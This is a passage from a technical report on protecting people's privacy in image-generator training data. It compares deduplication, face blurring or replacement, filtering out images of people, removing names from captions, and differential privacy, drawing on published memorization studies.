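Most of the near-copies researchers have found came from photographs that appear many times in the training data. Developers can therefore try to prevent near-copies through deduplication, which means keeping one copy of each photograph and deleting the rest. This can protect even people who have never heard of the dataset, because they don't have to find their own pictures or file requests, but one copy of every picture remains in the data.

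### Finding the copies

The simplest tool is a hash, or fingerprint, of each file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a program can find duplicates by looking for repeated hashes. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, reports about 500 million exact duplicates in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. But resizing a photograph changes its hash completely, so this method misses resized copies.

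A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks rather than on the exact bytes of its file. One simple kind shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. Two pictures count as near-duplicates if only a few of the 64 entries differ. This works for resized and recompressed copies, but cropping or mirroring a picture can change many of the entries.

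Developers compare embeddings to catch those copies as well. CLIP embeddings can make two different photographs of a birthday cake look like duplicates. Copy-detection software such as SSCD is better at matching a picture with its cropped, rotated or recoloured versions. Developers choose a similarity cut-off and treat any two pictures above it as duplicates.

Comparing every picture with every other is impractical, because $n$ pictures form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. For 500 million pictures, that is about 125 quadrillion. Developers therefore sort the pictures into $K$ clusters of similar embeddings and compare only within each cluster. If the clusters are equally large, the number of comparisons falls to roughly

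$$K\cdot\frac{(n/K)^2}{2}=\frac{n^2}{2K}$$

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed duplicate images in 2022 from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. In a test on part of the data, OpenAI grouped the images into 1,024 clusters and searched within each one, which found 85% of the duplicate pairs. The other pairs were split between clusters. OpenAI then clustered the data five times, with different boundaries each time, and found 97%. If the misses had been independent, five attempts would have found more than 99.9%, so some pairs evidently tend to be split every time.

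*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) describes a search for duplicates that needed much less equipment. LAION had already published CLIP embeddings of its pictures, which the researchers compressed and used to build an index that finds any picture's nearest neighbours. A machine with 32 GB of memory searched the whole collection in several days and flagged about 680 million pictures, close to a third, as duplicates. Judged against the uncompressed embeddings, 91% of the flags were correct, which leaves about 60 million doubtful. The researchers expected that the search had also missed some duplicates.

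Finally, the program groups matching pictures and keeps one from each group. The groups are worth saving because they could help with removal requests. Someone who finds her photograph at one web address could ask the maintainers to delete every row in its group. If they delete only the row she reported and deduplicate afterwards, the program may keep another copy.

### What a strict or loose cut-off costs

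A strict cut-off, which counts only almost identical pictures as duplicates, leaves crops and edited versions in the data. If a search misses 3% of the copies, a photograph with 400 copies still has 12, and one with 5,000 copies, which occurs in LAION-2B, still has 150.

Deduplication has shown a similar weakness in language models. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained with and without it. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original text, deduplication reduced the share that the models could reproduce from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because it had missed some of the copies.

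A loose similarity cut-off also deletes pictures that are similar but not duplicates. OpenAI's data, for example, included drawings of the same clock at one, two and three o'clock. Deleting all but one makes the model less likely to copy that clock, but it also removes examples of how clocks show the time. OpenAI's deduplication removed almost a quarter of the data, and the company worried that this would harm the model, but human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the deduplicated data.

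Some developers choose the cut-off to improve model performance, without considering privacy. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) describes adjusting it until 63% of a LAION collection was left, because earlier work had found that models performed best with 60% to 80% of the data. A cut-off chosen this way may miss cropped copies of a portrait. A developer could check by adding cropped, mirrored and recompressed versions of known portraits to the data and counting how many the search finds.

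Groups can include pictures that don't belong together even when nearly all the comparisons are right. If picture 1 matches picture 2, and picture 2 matches picture 3, a program that follows these matches puts all three in one group, even if pictures 1 and 3 have nothing in common. *VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a benchmark of 50,000 captioned pictures. One method made no false matches among the labelled test pairs. Yet its groups joined 7.7 million pairs of pictures that did not belong together, and one group grew to 33,362 pictures. Limiting the size of each group cut the number of wrongly joined pairs to 385.

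Limiting group size weakens privacy protection because it can leave more copies of the same photograph in the training data. With a limit of ten, 400 copies of a portrait would form at least 40 groups, and the program would keep at least one copy from each. Oversized groups do not harm the people pictured, since they only cause the program to delete more photographs. A developer who mainly wants to protect people should therefore accept some oversized groups, or repeat the search on the remaining pictures.

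### One photograph at 400 addresses, or 400 photographs

Two hypothetical people each appear in 400 rows of a training set. Person A was in an accident, and 400 news sites published the same portrait of her with the same caption. Person B is a boy whose parents have posted 400 different photographs of him on their blog, each with his name. Perfect deduplication would leave A with one row but B with all 400, because his photographs are all different.

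A model trained on the original data might return A's portrait to anyone who enters its caption. After deduplication, the portrait is about as safe as any other picture that occurs once. B is no safer than before, because he still has more than 364 photographs in the data, the number at which, by the first estimate, Stable Diffusion 1.5 began to draw recognizable celebrities from their names. Deduplication therefore guards against near-copies of photographs but does little to stop a model from drawing a recognizable person when given their name.

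Deduplication may even expose B slightly more. If it removes 30% of the data and the developer trains for the same number of steps, each remaining picture comes up $1/0.7\approx 1.4$ times as often. The developer can avoid this by training for fewer steps.

Loosening the cut-off would not help B much, because his photographs differ in age, clothes, pose and background. The developer could use face embeddings to group them, then cap the number of photographs per person. But the developer would have to run face recognition on everyone in the collection, which many people would consider a worse intrusion than the one it prevents.

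Many people fall between A and B. Someone with 400 rows might have 40 different photographs, each at ten web addresses. Deduplication would leave 40 rows, far below the threshold. Whether this makes the model less likely to produce a likeness of that person depends on how much the extra copies helped it learn the face, which the published thresholds don't show.

### Whether near-copies become rarer

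Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. A hundred copies are less than a millionth of the 160 million training images. The researchers looked for extractable images among the most duplicated ones, so the result doesn't show that a photograph with 50 copies is safe.

Training a model with and without the duplicates gives better evidence. Nasr and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny images, by removing 5,275 of them. Among about a million generated pictures, the number of training images that the model reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986, a 23% drop. Part of the drop may reflect the smaller collection, since the share of training images reproduced fell only from 2.6% to 2.2%.

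A model trained on a small collection of images goes through it many times, so it can retain even pictures that occur only once. The researchers expected deduplication to work much better for models like Stable Diffusion, where they had found a closer connection between duplicates and copying.

OpenAI generated pictures from 50,000 captions in its training data and checked the closest matches to training images by hand. It found a few hundred copies, almost all of them simple graphics, and every copied image had near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI then trained two models with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the deduplicated data. When it repeated the search with the second model, it found no copies, even after comparing each generated picture with the entire training set.

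OpenAI found no copies among 50,000 generated pictures, so the true rate for such captions is probably below 0.006%. But the test would easily miss a photograph that the model reproduces once in a hundred attempts, because OpenAI apparently generated only one picture per caption. Nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment, since the training data is private.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 ran a similar comparison, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). They trained small models on a dataset before and after removing pictures with an SSCD similarity above 0.5, then ran much the same test as the 2023 one of Stable Diffusion. Deduplication reduced the number of suspected copies to a fifth.

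Adding duplicates had the opposite effect in an experiment reported in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026). The more copies of one picture were added to a collection of celebrity faces used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 further, the more strongly the model retained that picture.

Later releases of Stable Diffusion also copy less than earlier ones. Webster started with the two million most duplicated images in LAION-2B and ran Stable Diffusion 1 on their captions for a single denoising step. A caption that leads to a copy tends to give a sharp picture after that one step, while other captions give a blur, so this quickly narrowed the list. The table shows what Webster found in several models. The shared layouts are templates like those described earlier, in which only part of the picture changes.

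| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies | Shared layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes, with a perceptual hash | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 32 |

The comparison favors the newer models because Webster chose the captions partly by how Stable Diffusion 1 responded to them. Webster also tested Midjourney with only about 100 prompts, entered by hand. Realistic Vision is a version of Stable Diffusion 1 trained further to make its pictures look more like photographs. It returns many of the same images, so developers have to remove duplicates before they train the base model.

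Stable Diffusion 2.1 still produces some possible copies of training images in ordinary use, despite deduplication. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) gave it 100,000 user-written prompts and compared the results with some 400 million training images. About 1.2% of the generated images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image, which often indicates copying. Some of these matches were false alarms caused by plain textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the training data, so it may have missed other copies. The researchers did not run the same test on Stable Diffusion 1, so the figure doesn't show how much deduplication helped.

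*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that with Stable Diffusion 3, only 39 of 500 captions associated with copying in older models gave a similarity above even 0.3. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Webster collected those captions using Stable Diffusion 1. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) also had few copied pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and left systematic study of such models to future research.

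### Whether padding explains the drop

Stable Diffusion 2 differed from its predecessor in more than its training data. Kim and No (2026) argue in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that exact copies nearly disappeared mainly because of a change in how the software handles short prompts.

The text encoder takes exactly 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Captions known to trigger copying have fewer than 40, so the software fills the remaining places with padding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads by repeating the marker that ends the text. When OpenAI trained CLIP, it used only this marker's embedding to represent the whole caption. The image generator therefore receives something close to a summary of the caption dozens of times, and Kim and No believe this repetition ties the generator too closely to particular pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1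 uses a different version of CLIP, which pads with exclamation marks.

Kim and No collected 458 captions that each reliably make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a particular training picture. They changed parts of the encoded caption and measured how similar the new output was to the original, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Blanking out the padding reduced the similarity to 0.07, while blanking out the embeddings of the caption's own words reduced it only to 0.42. Replacing the repeated end marker with exclamation marks reduced it to 0.14.

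These experiments show convincingly how Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a memorized picture from a caption. They don't establish why Stable Diffusion 2.1 reproduces fewer memorized pictures, because Kim and No did not retrain any model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to rely on the repeated end marker, so removing it breaks the connection between caption and picture. A model trained from the start with exclamation marks instead of repeated end markers might reproduce the same picture using the single end marker or the words of the caption.

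Other results support deduplication as the explanation. In Webster's test, exact copies fell from 71 to 4 between the two versions, while shared layouts fell only from 45 to 21. One would expect this pattern from deduplication, because a perceptual hash finds exact copies easily but misses many shared layouts. If the new padding generally kept the model from retaining pictures, shared layouts should have fallen more. Somepalli and colleagues also trained models starting from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and those models still copied training images.

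OpenAI's two models differed only in their training data, so deduplication alone can greatly reduce copying. However, the new padding may have contributed to the improvement in Stable Diffusion 2.

An experiment with four small models could separate the effects of duplicates and padding. Two would train on data with duplicates and two on data without them. In each pair, one model would use the repeated end marker as padding and the other would use exclamation marks, with everything else the same. If padding is the main cause of copying, the model with duplicates and exclamation marks should copy little, and the model with deduplicated data and repeated end markers should copy a lot. If duplicates are the main cause, the results should be reversed. A developer can both deduplicate the data and change the padding without waiting for the answer.

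### Repeated captions

Image generators never reproduce some pictures that have thousands of duplicates in the training data. Webster and colleagues suspected that this depends on how varied and distinctive the captions are, and Somepalli and colleagues tested the idea.

They first searched eight million LAION images for pictures with at least 250 near-identical copies and found about 50. They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 forty captions for each picture. The model copied only the pictures whose captions were very similar to one another. They describe a specific caption as working like a key that retrieves one picture. This fits Kim and colleagues' derivation, in which copying depends on a low training loss for one picture paired with one caption.

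The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 10,000 LAION images, some of which appeared five times as often as the rest. They scored each model by the 95th percentile of its outputs' similarity to training images. The score was 0.663 when the repeated images kept the same caption and 0.576 when their captions varied. A model trained without repeated images scored 0.638, higher than the model trained with varied captions.

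In another version, software wrote 20 new captions for each image, and the model was trained with one of these or the original, chosen at random. This reduced the score from 0.663 to 0.470 with repeated images and from 0.638 to 0.420 without them. Somepalli and colleagues therefore suggest using a loose cut-off to find near-duplicates and giving them new captions instead of deleting them.

A portrait that a news agency distributes with a fixed caption is thus at greater risk of being reproduced than a snapshot that relatives post with their own words. New captions might also help person B, because captioning software usually has no access to the boy's name. But the researchers kept the original caption as one of the 21 options. To protect private individuals, a developer should leave out the original caption, or at least delete the name from it.

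Captions also matter when choosing which copy to keep. Liu and colleagues examined 187 deletions from groups in which the program had kept one picture with its caption. Depending on how strictly they counted, between 70 and 141 deletions lost a fact that no remaining caption contained. They regard this as a defect, and for most purposes it is, but losing a private person's name is an improvement. A developer could therefore deliberately keep the copy whose caption names nobody.

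### Copies that survive and pictures that occur once

Ordinary deduplication often misses pictures that share a layout but differ in one part. Yarkoni and colleagues confirmed that existing lists of duplicates in LAION's data miss many variants of the same shop picture. Webster suggests a looser search for duplicates. A developer could also mask the part that changes, such as the design on a T-shirt, and compare the rest, which would group the pictures by the person wearing the shirt.

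Deduplication cannot protect a picture that occurs only once, such as the three unusual images that Imagen reproduced. Somepalli and colleagues found that models trained without duplicates were more likely to copy simple pictures than complicated ones. A portrait against a plain wall might therefore be at greater risk than a crowded party snapshot. The correlation between complexity and similarity was modest, at about −0.3, and some of it may be due to the copy-detection software, which tends to mistake plain pictures for one another.

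A few missed copies may also be enough to have a detectable effect on a model. Nasr and colleagues added pictures of random noise to the training data of small models and measured how much better each model handled them than similar pictures it had never trained on. Some of the noise pictures reached the highest possible score on this measure after being added only twice. This doesn't mean that the model could reproduce them, and noise is very unlike a photograph. But a developer could use such pictures to test whether a few leftover copies affect a model.

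### Training time and the size of the collection

With a small enough collection, a model will eventually copy pictures even if there are no duplicates. The models in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* drew decent faces after about 100,000 training steps. With $n$ faces in the collection, they began copying after roughly this many steps:

$$\tau_{\text{copy}}\approx 300\,n$$

A model trained on 1,000 faces would begin copying them after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 32,768 faces after nearly ten million. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would begin before the model could draw well. A network twice as wide took about half as many steps both to draw well and to begin copying. Above a certain number of pictures, which depends on the network, copying should never begin, because the network is too small to retain the details of so many.

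Copying begins later in training when the collection is larger, even if each picture comes up just as often as in a smaller collection. The researchers tested this by using every picture at every step. Their explanation is that a network first learns the smooth, general patterns of the data and only much later the fine detail that distinguishes one training picture from another, which takes longer to fit when there are more pictures.

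This is compatible with the evidence on duplicates, since repeated passes through a collection affect all its pictures equally, while duplicates give one picture extra weight. The rule about training time is most useful for small collections, such as a hospital's scans or pictures chosen for a final stage of training. The exact figures won't apply to a large model trained with captions, because the researchers used images of faces that were only 32 by 32 pixels, with no text.

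A developer can watch for memorization by holding back some pictures from training and comparing the model's loss on them with its loss on the training pictures. In these experiments, the loss on the held-back faces began to rise some time before copies appeared, so that would be a good point to stop training. But the loss is an average over many pictures, so it may not reveal that a model has memorized a single portrait that the deduplication missed.

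## Blurring faces or leaving them out before training

Deduplication leaves one copy of each photograph in the training data, so it barely helps a child whose parents have posted hundreds of different photographs. To protect people like this child as well, a developer can blur faces, replace them with artificial ones, drop every image that contains a person, or keep the faces and remove names from the captions. The table shows what each measure should achieve, given how image generators learn.

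| Measure | Near-copy of a photograph | Likeness from a name | What the generator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring faces | Hides the face, but the rest can reappear | Prevents it if few clear photographs remain | The ability to draw clear faces |
| Replacing faces | Removes the real face, but the rest can reappear | Prevents it if few real faces remain | Some realism, depending on the replacements |
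| Dropping images of people | Prevents it for every image the filter catches | Prevents it if few photographs remain | People, and whatever else those images showed |
| Removing names from captions | Doesn't prevent it, but separates the picture from the name | Mostly prevents it | Public figures' names too, unless the developer keeps them |

None of these measures stops a user from making a likeness out of photographs that the user supplies.

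### How CommonPool blurs faces

Blurring, replacing and dropping all depend on software that finds the faces or people. The best-documented example is CommonPool, where Gadre and colleagues used a free face detector called SCRFD. They shrank each image to fit into 224 by 224 pixels to reduce computation. The detector draws a box around each possible face and scores it, and the team discarded boxes that scored below 0.3.

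They tested the detector on 3,293 random images. An image counted as a success only if the detector had found every clearly visible face, and cartoon faces did not count. Precision is the share of flagged images that really contain faces, and recall is the share of images with faces that the detector catches. The counts below follow from the percentages the team published:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{478}{478+152}=75.87\%,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{478}{478+50}=90.53\%$$

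Rekognition, Amazon's commercial detector, had a precision of 86.09% and a recall of 93.75%. It missed 33 images, compared with 50 for SCRFD. Recall matters more than precision for privacy, because blurring something other than a face by mistake doesn't expose anyone.

The download script blurs the boxes with a method from *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* by Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021). It makes a blurred copy of the whole image and a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the face boxes and 0 outside. It blurs the mask too, so that its edges fade gradually, and then mixes the original $I$ with the blurred copy:

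$$I_{\text{new}}=M\,I_{\text{blurred}}+(1-M)\,I$$

Hong and colleagues checked how many faces escape this treatment. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 random CommonPool images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and SCRFD had marked none. Looking at these by hand, they found that 357 showed drawings or cartoons, 234 showed no face at all, and 854 showed human faces. Scaled up to the whole dataset, this gives

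$$\frac{854}{100{,}000}\times 12.8\ \text{billion}\approx 109\ \text{million}$$

images with unblurred faces. The interval is 100 to 119 million, with the same correction as in the résumé estimate.

The true number is probably higher. Rekognition misses some faces too, and the count leaves out pictures in which SCRFD found some of the faces but not all. In roughly 1,500 further images, Rekognition detected more faces than SCRFD. Some of those extra detections will be false alarms, but others may be real faces left unblurred in group photographs. The developers' own test also suggests a higher number. Its miss rate, 50 images out of 3,293, corresponds to about 190 million images in the whole dataset, although with so few cases the figure could be between 140 and 250 million.

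Most of the missed faces were small, with boxes of less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. In a picture 512 pixels wide, a face that size is only nine pixels wide after the picture is shrunk for the detector. A developer could probably catch more faces by running the detector on larger images or by accepting boxes with lower scores, but this would mean more computing and more false alarms.

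An image generator can't learn much about a person's appearance from a face 20 pixels wide, so the estimate of 109 million overstates how many faces a model could learn in detail. But Hong and colleagues found that the detector had also missed many clear, high-quality faces. Of the 854 images, 52 included a name in the caption or the picture, and 48 unmistakably showed a child under 13. Each group would amount to more than six million images in the full dataset. The detector also missed 20 of the 139 faces in the rows that combined a full name with a person's religion, race or sexual orientation.

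On average, the faces the detector missed were darker and younger than those it caught. Dim lighting may explain some of the darkness, and the ages were Rekognition's estimates, but earlier research has found that face detectors do worse on people with darker skin. Gadre and colleagues had tested SCRFD for such a bias on FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, sex and age, and it found the central face in every picture. Central faces are easier to detect, though, so SCRFD could still miss some groups' faces more often in ordinary snapshots.

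Users can also switch the blurring off, since it takes place on their own computers. The published table lists the positions of the faces so that the script can blur them, but anyone building a collection of faces can use the same positions to crop them out. A developer who stores the pictures can avoid both problems by blurring the faces once and deleting the originals and the face positions.

### Why recognition tests understate the cost

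Yang and colleagues measured how much blurring the faces in ImageNet hurts software that learns from it to name the object in a picture. Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are about people, but 17% of its 1.43 million images contain a face. Rekognition drew boxes around the faces, which paid workers then corrected. The researchers trained 15 kinds of network on the original pictures, on copies with blurred faces, and on copies with a grey box over each face.

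The networks named the object correctly in 70.0% of the original pictures on average, compared with 69.4% after blurring and 69.1% with grey boxes. Accuracy fell much more for objects held or worn near the face. For masks and harmonicas, the share of pictures in which the right answer was among the network's top five fell by about nine percentage points.

Gadre and colleagues made a similar comparison with CLIP models trained on CommonPool. Blurring faces reduced ImageNet accuracy from 20.9% to 19.6% with one data filter and from 28.7% to 28.2% with another. The average score over a wider set of tasks fell by only 0.3 points in each case. They warned that blurring might do more harm to a generator that has to draw faces.

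The warning is justified. Hiding the owner's face barely affects how accurately a network labels a picture "husky". But an image generator has to draw the whole picture, and its training loss covers the face as well as the dog. If every face in the training data is blurred, the generator minimizes its loss by drawing blurred faces. The result for harmonicas is therefore a better guide than the average to what a generator would lose.

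*Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) reports a test of face blurring on OASIS, a generator that turns a map of labelled regions such as "road" and "person" into a picture. The researchers trained OASIS on three image collections with blurred faces and compared the results with those its developers had published for the original pictures. They measured quality with FID, a common score for how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. With blurred faces, the score rose from 17.0 to 18.8 on the first collection, from 28.3 to 29.1 on the second, and from 47.7 to 48.0 on the third.

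These losses look modest, but they don't show how well the model trained on blurred faces could draw a face. The researchers compared its output with photographs whose faces were also blurred, so a model that drew a realistic blur in place of every face would not have scored worse for it.

According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the team behind this image generator removed pictures with blurred or pixelated faces at the stage meant to improve its portraits, citing privacy as one reason. This seems to work against privacy, because it discards pictures in which somebody has already hidden a face and keeps those with visible faces. At the same stage, the team searched its data specifically for photographs of celebrities.

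A developer could instead blur the faces in pictures from the web and use portraits of consenting people to teach the model to draw faces. This would take a great many volunteers, since models trained on a few thousand portraits tend to copy them.

### Replacing faces with artificial ones

Replacing real faces with artificial ones would avoid teaching the model to draw blurred faces. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work on Google Street View that hid faces and licence plates partly by inpainting, which fills a gap in a picture with invented content. There is little evidence on how well a generator learns from such pictures.

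Replacing faces has an advantage if the software invents a new one each time. Twelve captioned photographs of Nora would then show twelve different strangers, and the model would have no consistent face to associate with her name. If the software always gave her the same invented face, the model could learn to associate that face with her name, which would mislead people but wouldn't expose her.

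Any face that the detector misses stays in the picture. The artificial faces may also contain traces of the real photographs used to create them, as all six collections of artificial faces described earlier did. A developer should therefore test the face generator for near-copies before using it on millions of pictures.

### What blurring leaves in the picture

If a developer blurs Nora's face in the birthday snapshot, her hair, her dress, her sister's living room and the caption with her full name all remain. If the model reproduces the snapshot, her friends will still recognize her, and strangers who used the caption as a prompt already know who she is. Yang and colleagues stress that hiding faces gives no formal guarantee of privacy, because people and software can identify someone from cues such as height and clothing. Blurring the photograph in a passport also leaves the passport number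 legible.

A blurred face can still contain enough information to identify the person. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes networks trained on faces that YouTube's blurring tool had obscured. They picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. This attack works only for someone who already has a list of candidates and pictures of them. A plain grey box removes everything it covers, and in the ImageNet experiment it reduced accuracy only slightly more than blurring did.

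Hong and colleagues point out that models trained on CommonPool with blurred faces can still classify people by race and gender well above chance. The dataset's developers suggested that the models may pick up this information from other parts of the picture or from faces that the detector missed. A better detector would help only with the missed faces. The finding doesn't mean that these models can identify individuals, since millions of people share a race and a gender.

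Developers can also corrupt the whole picture, which would protect details such as a dress or a living room as well as the face. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) discusses Ambient Diffusion, which trains the model only on heavily corrupted images. It reduced copying, but the FID score worsened from 8.81 to 11.7. Blurring faces worsened OASIS's score by less, although scores from different models and collections aren't strictly comparable.

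### Training without pictures of people

Dropping a picture removes the body, the setting and the caption as well as the face. *GLIDE* (2021) describes how OpenAI dropped pictures of people from the training data for the public version of its image generator GLIDE. The company started with several hundred million images. It wanted to find people in any situation, which face detectors often fail to do, so it labelled several thousand images by hand and trained a classifier on their CLIP embeddings to detect people. An early version of the classifier missed some people in dim light or behind objects, and switching to a more detailed CLIP model fixed the cases OpenAI had noticed.

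OpenAI set the classifier to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people. It then ran the classifier on another 1,024 images and found nobody in the ones that passed. But a check of that size can't rule out that about 0.3% of the remaining images show people, which would be about 900,000 out of 300 million.

When OpenAI staff tried to make the filtered model draw people, they got no recognizable humans. They also generated images from 30,000 training captions, compared each with the original picture, and inspected the closest pairs, finding no faithful copies. If the filter worked as well as it appeared to, the model could hardly reproduce a private person's photograph or draw that person from a name.

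The filtered model can't draw a crowd, a surgeon or a child on a swing, which would make it useless for many customers. OpenAI found that it also drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data, probably because it had fewer images to learn from. Dropping every CommonPool image in which SCRFD marks a face would remove between 19% and 25% of the data, judging by the two tests of the detector.

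Filtering the generator's training data doesn't filter the data used to train its other components, such as a ready-made text encoder. When OpenAI steered the filtered model with a CLIP model trained on unfiltered pictures, the combination produced some recognizable facial expressions.

It is hard to leave out every picture of one group of people. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tried to remove all children from the training data, so that nobody could use the model to make abuse images. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, and the best found 94%. In a dataset of billions, this would leave millions of pictures of children. Models trained on the filtered data could still generate children, although these looked at least six years older than without filtering. Filtering also made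 the models worse at generating related subjects, such as playgrounds.

The experiment concerned children in general, not any particular child. Although a model can learn what children look like from whatever pictures remain, it needs pictures of a particular boy to learn his face. Suppose his parents' blog has 400 captioned photographs of him and a detector misses a tenth of them. That leaves 40 clear ones, far below 234, the lowest published imitation threshold. An imperfect filter may therefore keep a model from memorizing individual faces even if it fails to remove a whole group.

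This reasoning has two limits. Detectors don't miss pictures at random, so a boy whose parents photograph him mostly in dim light might have many more unblurred pictures left. The reasoning also doesn't apply to near-copies. If 300 websites publish the same portrait, the detector will probably find the face in nearly all the copies or in almost none, though differences in size and cropping may change the result for some. For heavily copied portraits, a developer should group the duplicates first and blur the face in every copy if the detector finds it in any of them.

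### Removing names from captions

A developer who wants to keep clear faces can remove the names instead, so that the model has little chance to link them. The simplest method is to replace every original caption with one written by software. In *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) describe doing this for 12.4 million public-domain images, partly to protect privacy. Captioning about 29 million candidate images took eight graphics processors roughly 18 days. At that rate, captioning the 2.32 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B in the same time would take 640 such processors, which a large company can easily afford.

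Captioning software can also add names. Meyer and colleagues worried that it would credit old paintings to living artists with a similar style, so they checked the captions against a list of artists and deleted such mentions. Private people's names are more likely to come from text inside the picture. Qwen-Image's developers told their captioning software to quote any words visible in the image. If the cake is iced with "Happy 40th, Nora Feldhaus", the new caption would contain her name again. The developer would need to blur the text as well, or search the new captions for names.

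Replacing captions with software-written ones is less reliable for removing famous names, because the software may recognize the subject. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes CommonCanvas, a family of generators trained on about 70 million Creative Commons photographs with software-written captions. People who compared its largest model with Stable Diffusion 2 rated the two about equally good, so replacing captions doesn't necessarily ruin a model. Yet *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that one CommonCanvas model draws a recognizable Spider-Man or Darth Vader when a prompt names them. The captioning software may have recognized the characters in photographs and added their names. It could do the same for a film star, but it would be unlikely to recognize a private person like Nora.

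New captions have a drawback too. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* calls the original captions a vital source of real-world knowledge, such as the names of plants, that software-written ones often lack. Qwen-Image's developers therefore trained it on original, rewritten and combined captions. A compromise would be to keep the original captions but delete all personal names except those on a list of public figures. Software that finds names makes many mistakes, as the audit of CommonPool found. The name of a private individual called Michael Jordan would also stay in the captions, though his pictures would be a tiny share of those with that name.

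Some users suspect that Black Forest Labs did something like this with its Flux models, which draw celebrities rather poorly. Alper and colleagues cite only GitHub and Reddit posts as support for this, and their results suggest that any removal was incomplete. For the more famous half of the people they tested, they could still use the faces drawn by the two Flux models to tell real names from made-up ones, with scores of 0.89 and 0.84, against 0.5 for guessing. The models may have learned some of the names from captions that kept them, or partly through their text encoders.

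Removing names doesn't stop a model from retaining a photograph. A detailed new caption may fit only one picture in the dataset, and a caption that specific can trigger a near-copy. Strangers would be unlikely to type the caption word for word, and they wouldn't learn Nora's name from it. But the near-copy would show her face clearly, and they might find her name with a face search.

### The missing experiment

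There seems to be no published experiment that compares how well an image generator reproduces real people when trained with and without face filtering. In the closest studies, the researchers who trained OASIS on blurred faces measured only image quality, and Creţu and colleagues tested whether a model could draw any child at all. OpenAI had a model of the same size as the filtered GLIDE, trained on unfiltered data, but reported the test for copies only for the filtered one. The protection that the table at the start of this section describes is therefore an expectation based on how the models learn.

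Researchers could run such an experiment by adding hundreds of captioned photographs of some volunteers to the training data, along with hundreds of copies of one photograph of each of the others. They would train small models, one on the unchanged data and one for each of the four measures, then test whether each model produces near-copies of the photographs, or likenesses of the volunteers when prompted with their names. Face-comparison software can't judge a copy with a blurred face, so the researchers would also have to ask the volunteers' friends whether they recognize the person.

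## Training with differential privacy

The measures described so far change the training data, and developers can check whether they worked only by testing prompts. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the probability that training produces any particular model. Developers achieve it by adding random noise during training. The limit holds for every prompt, including those nobody has tested.

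### What the guarantee promises

Imagine that a developer trains the same model twice, once with Nora's snapshot in the data and once without it. Training involves chance, so each version could turn out in many ways. Let $D$ be the dataset with the snapshot, $D'$ the one without it, and $M$ the training procedure. Let $S$ be any set of possible results, such as all the models that return the snapshot when prompted with its caption. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such set and every two datasets that differ by one record,

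$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Any outcome is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the snapshot as without it, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the noise $\epsilon$ in the earlier formulas, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Most experiments with image generators use $\varepsilon=1$, which makes the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ about 2.7, or $\varepsilon=10$, which makes it about 22,000.

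Even a factor of 22,000 can be small enough to prevent near-copies, because a model that has never trained on the snapshot will practically never produce it by accident. If that chance is one in a trillion, training on the snapshot with $\varepsilon=10$ raises it to at most one in 45 million, plus $\delta$.

The same budget does little to hide whether a picture was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it was could become 99.995% sure by studying the model, compared with at most 73% for $\varepsilon=1$. This hardly matters for a snapshot from a public blog, but it might for a patient, because being in a collection of tumour scans reveals the diagnosis.

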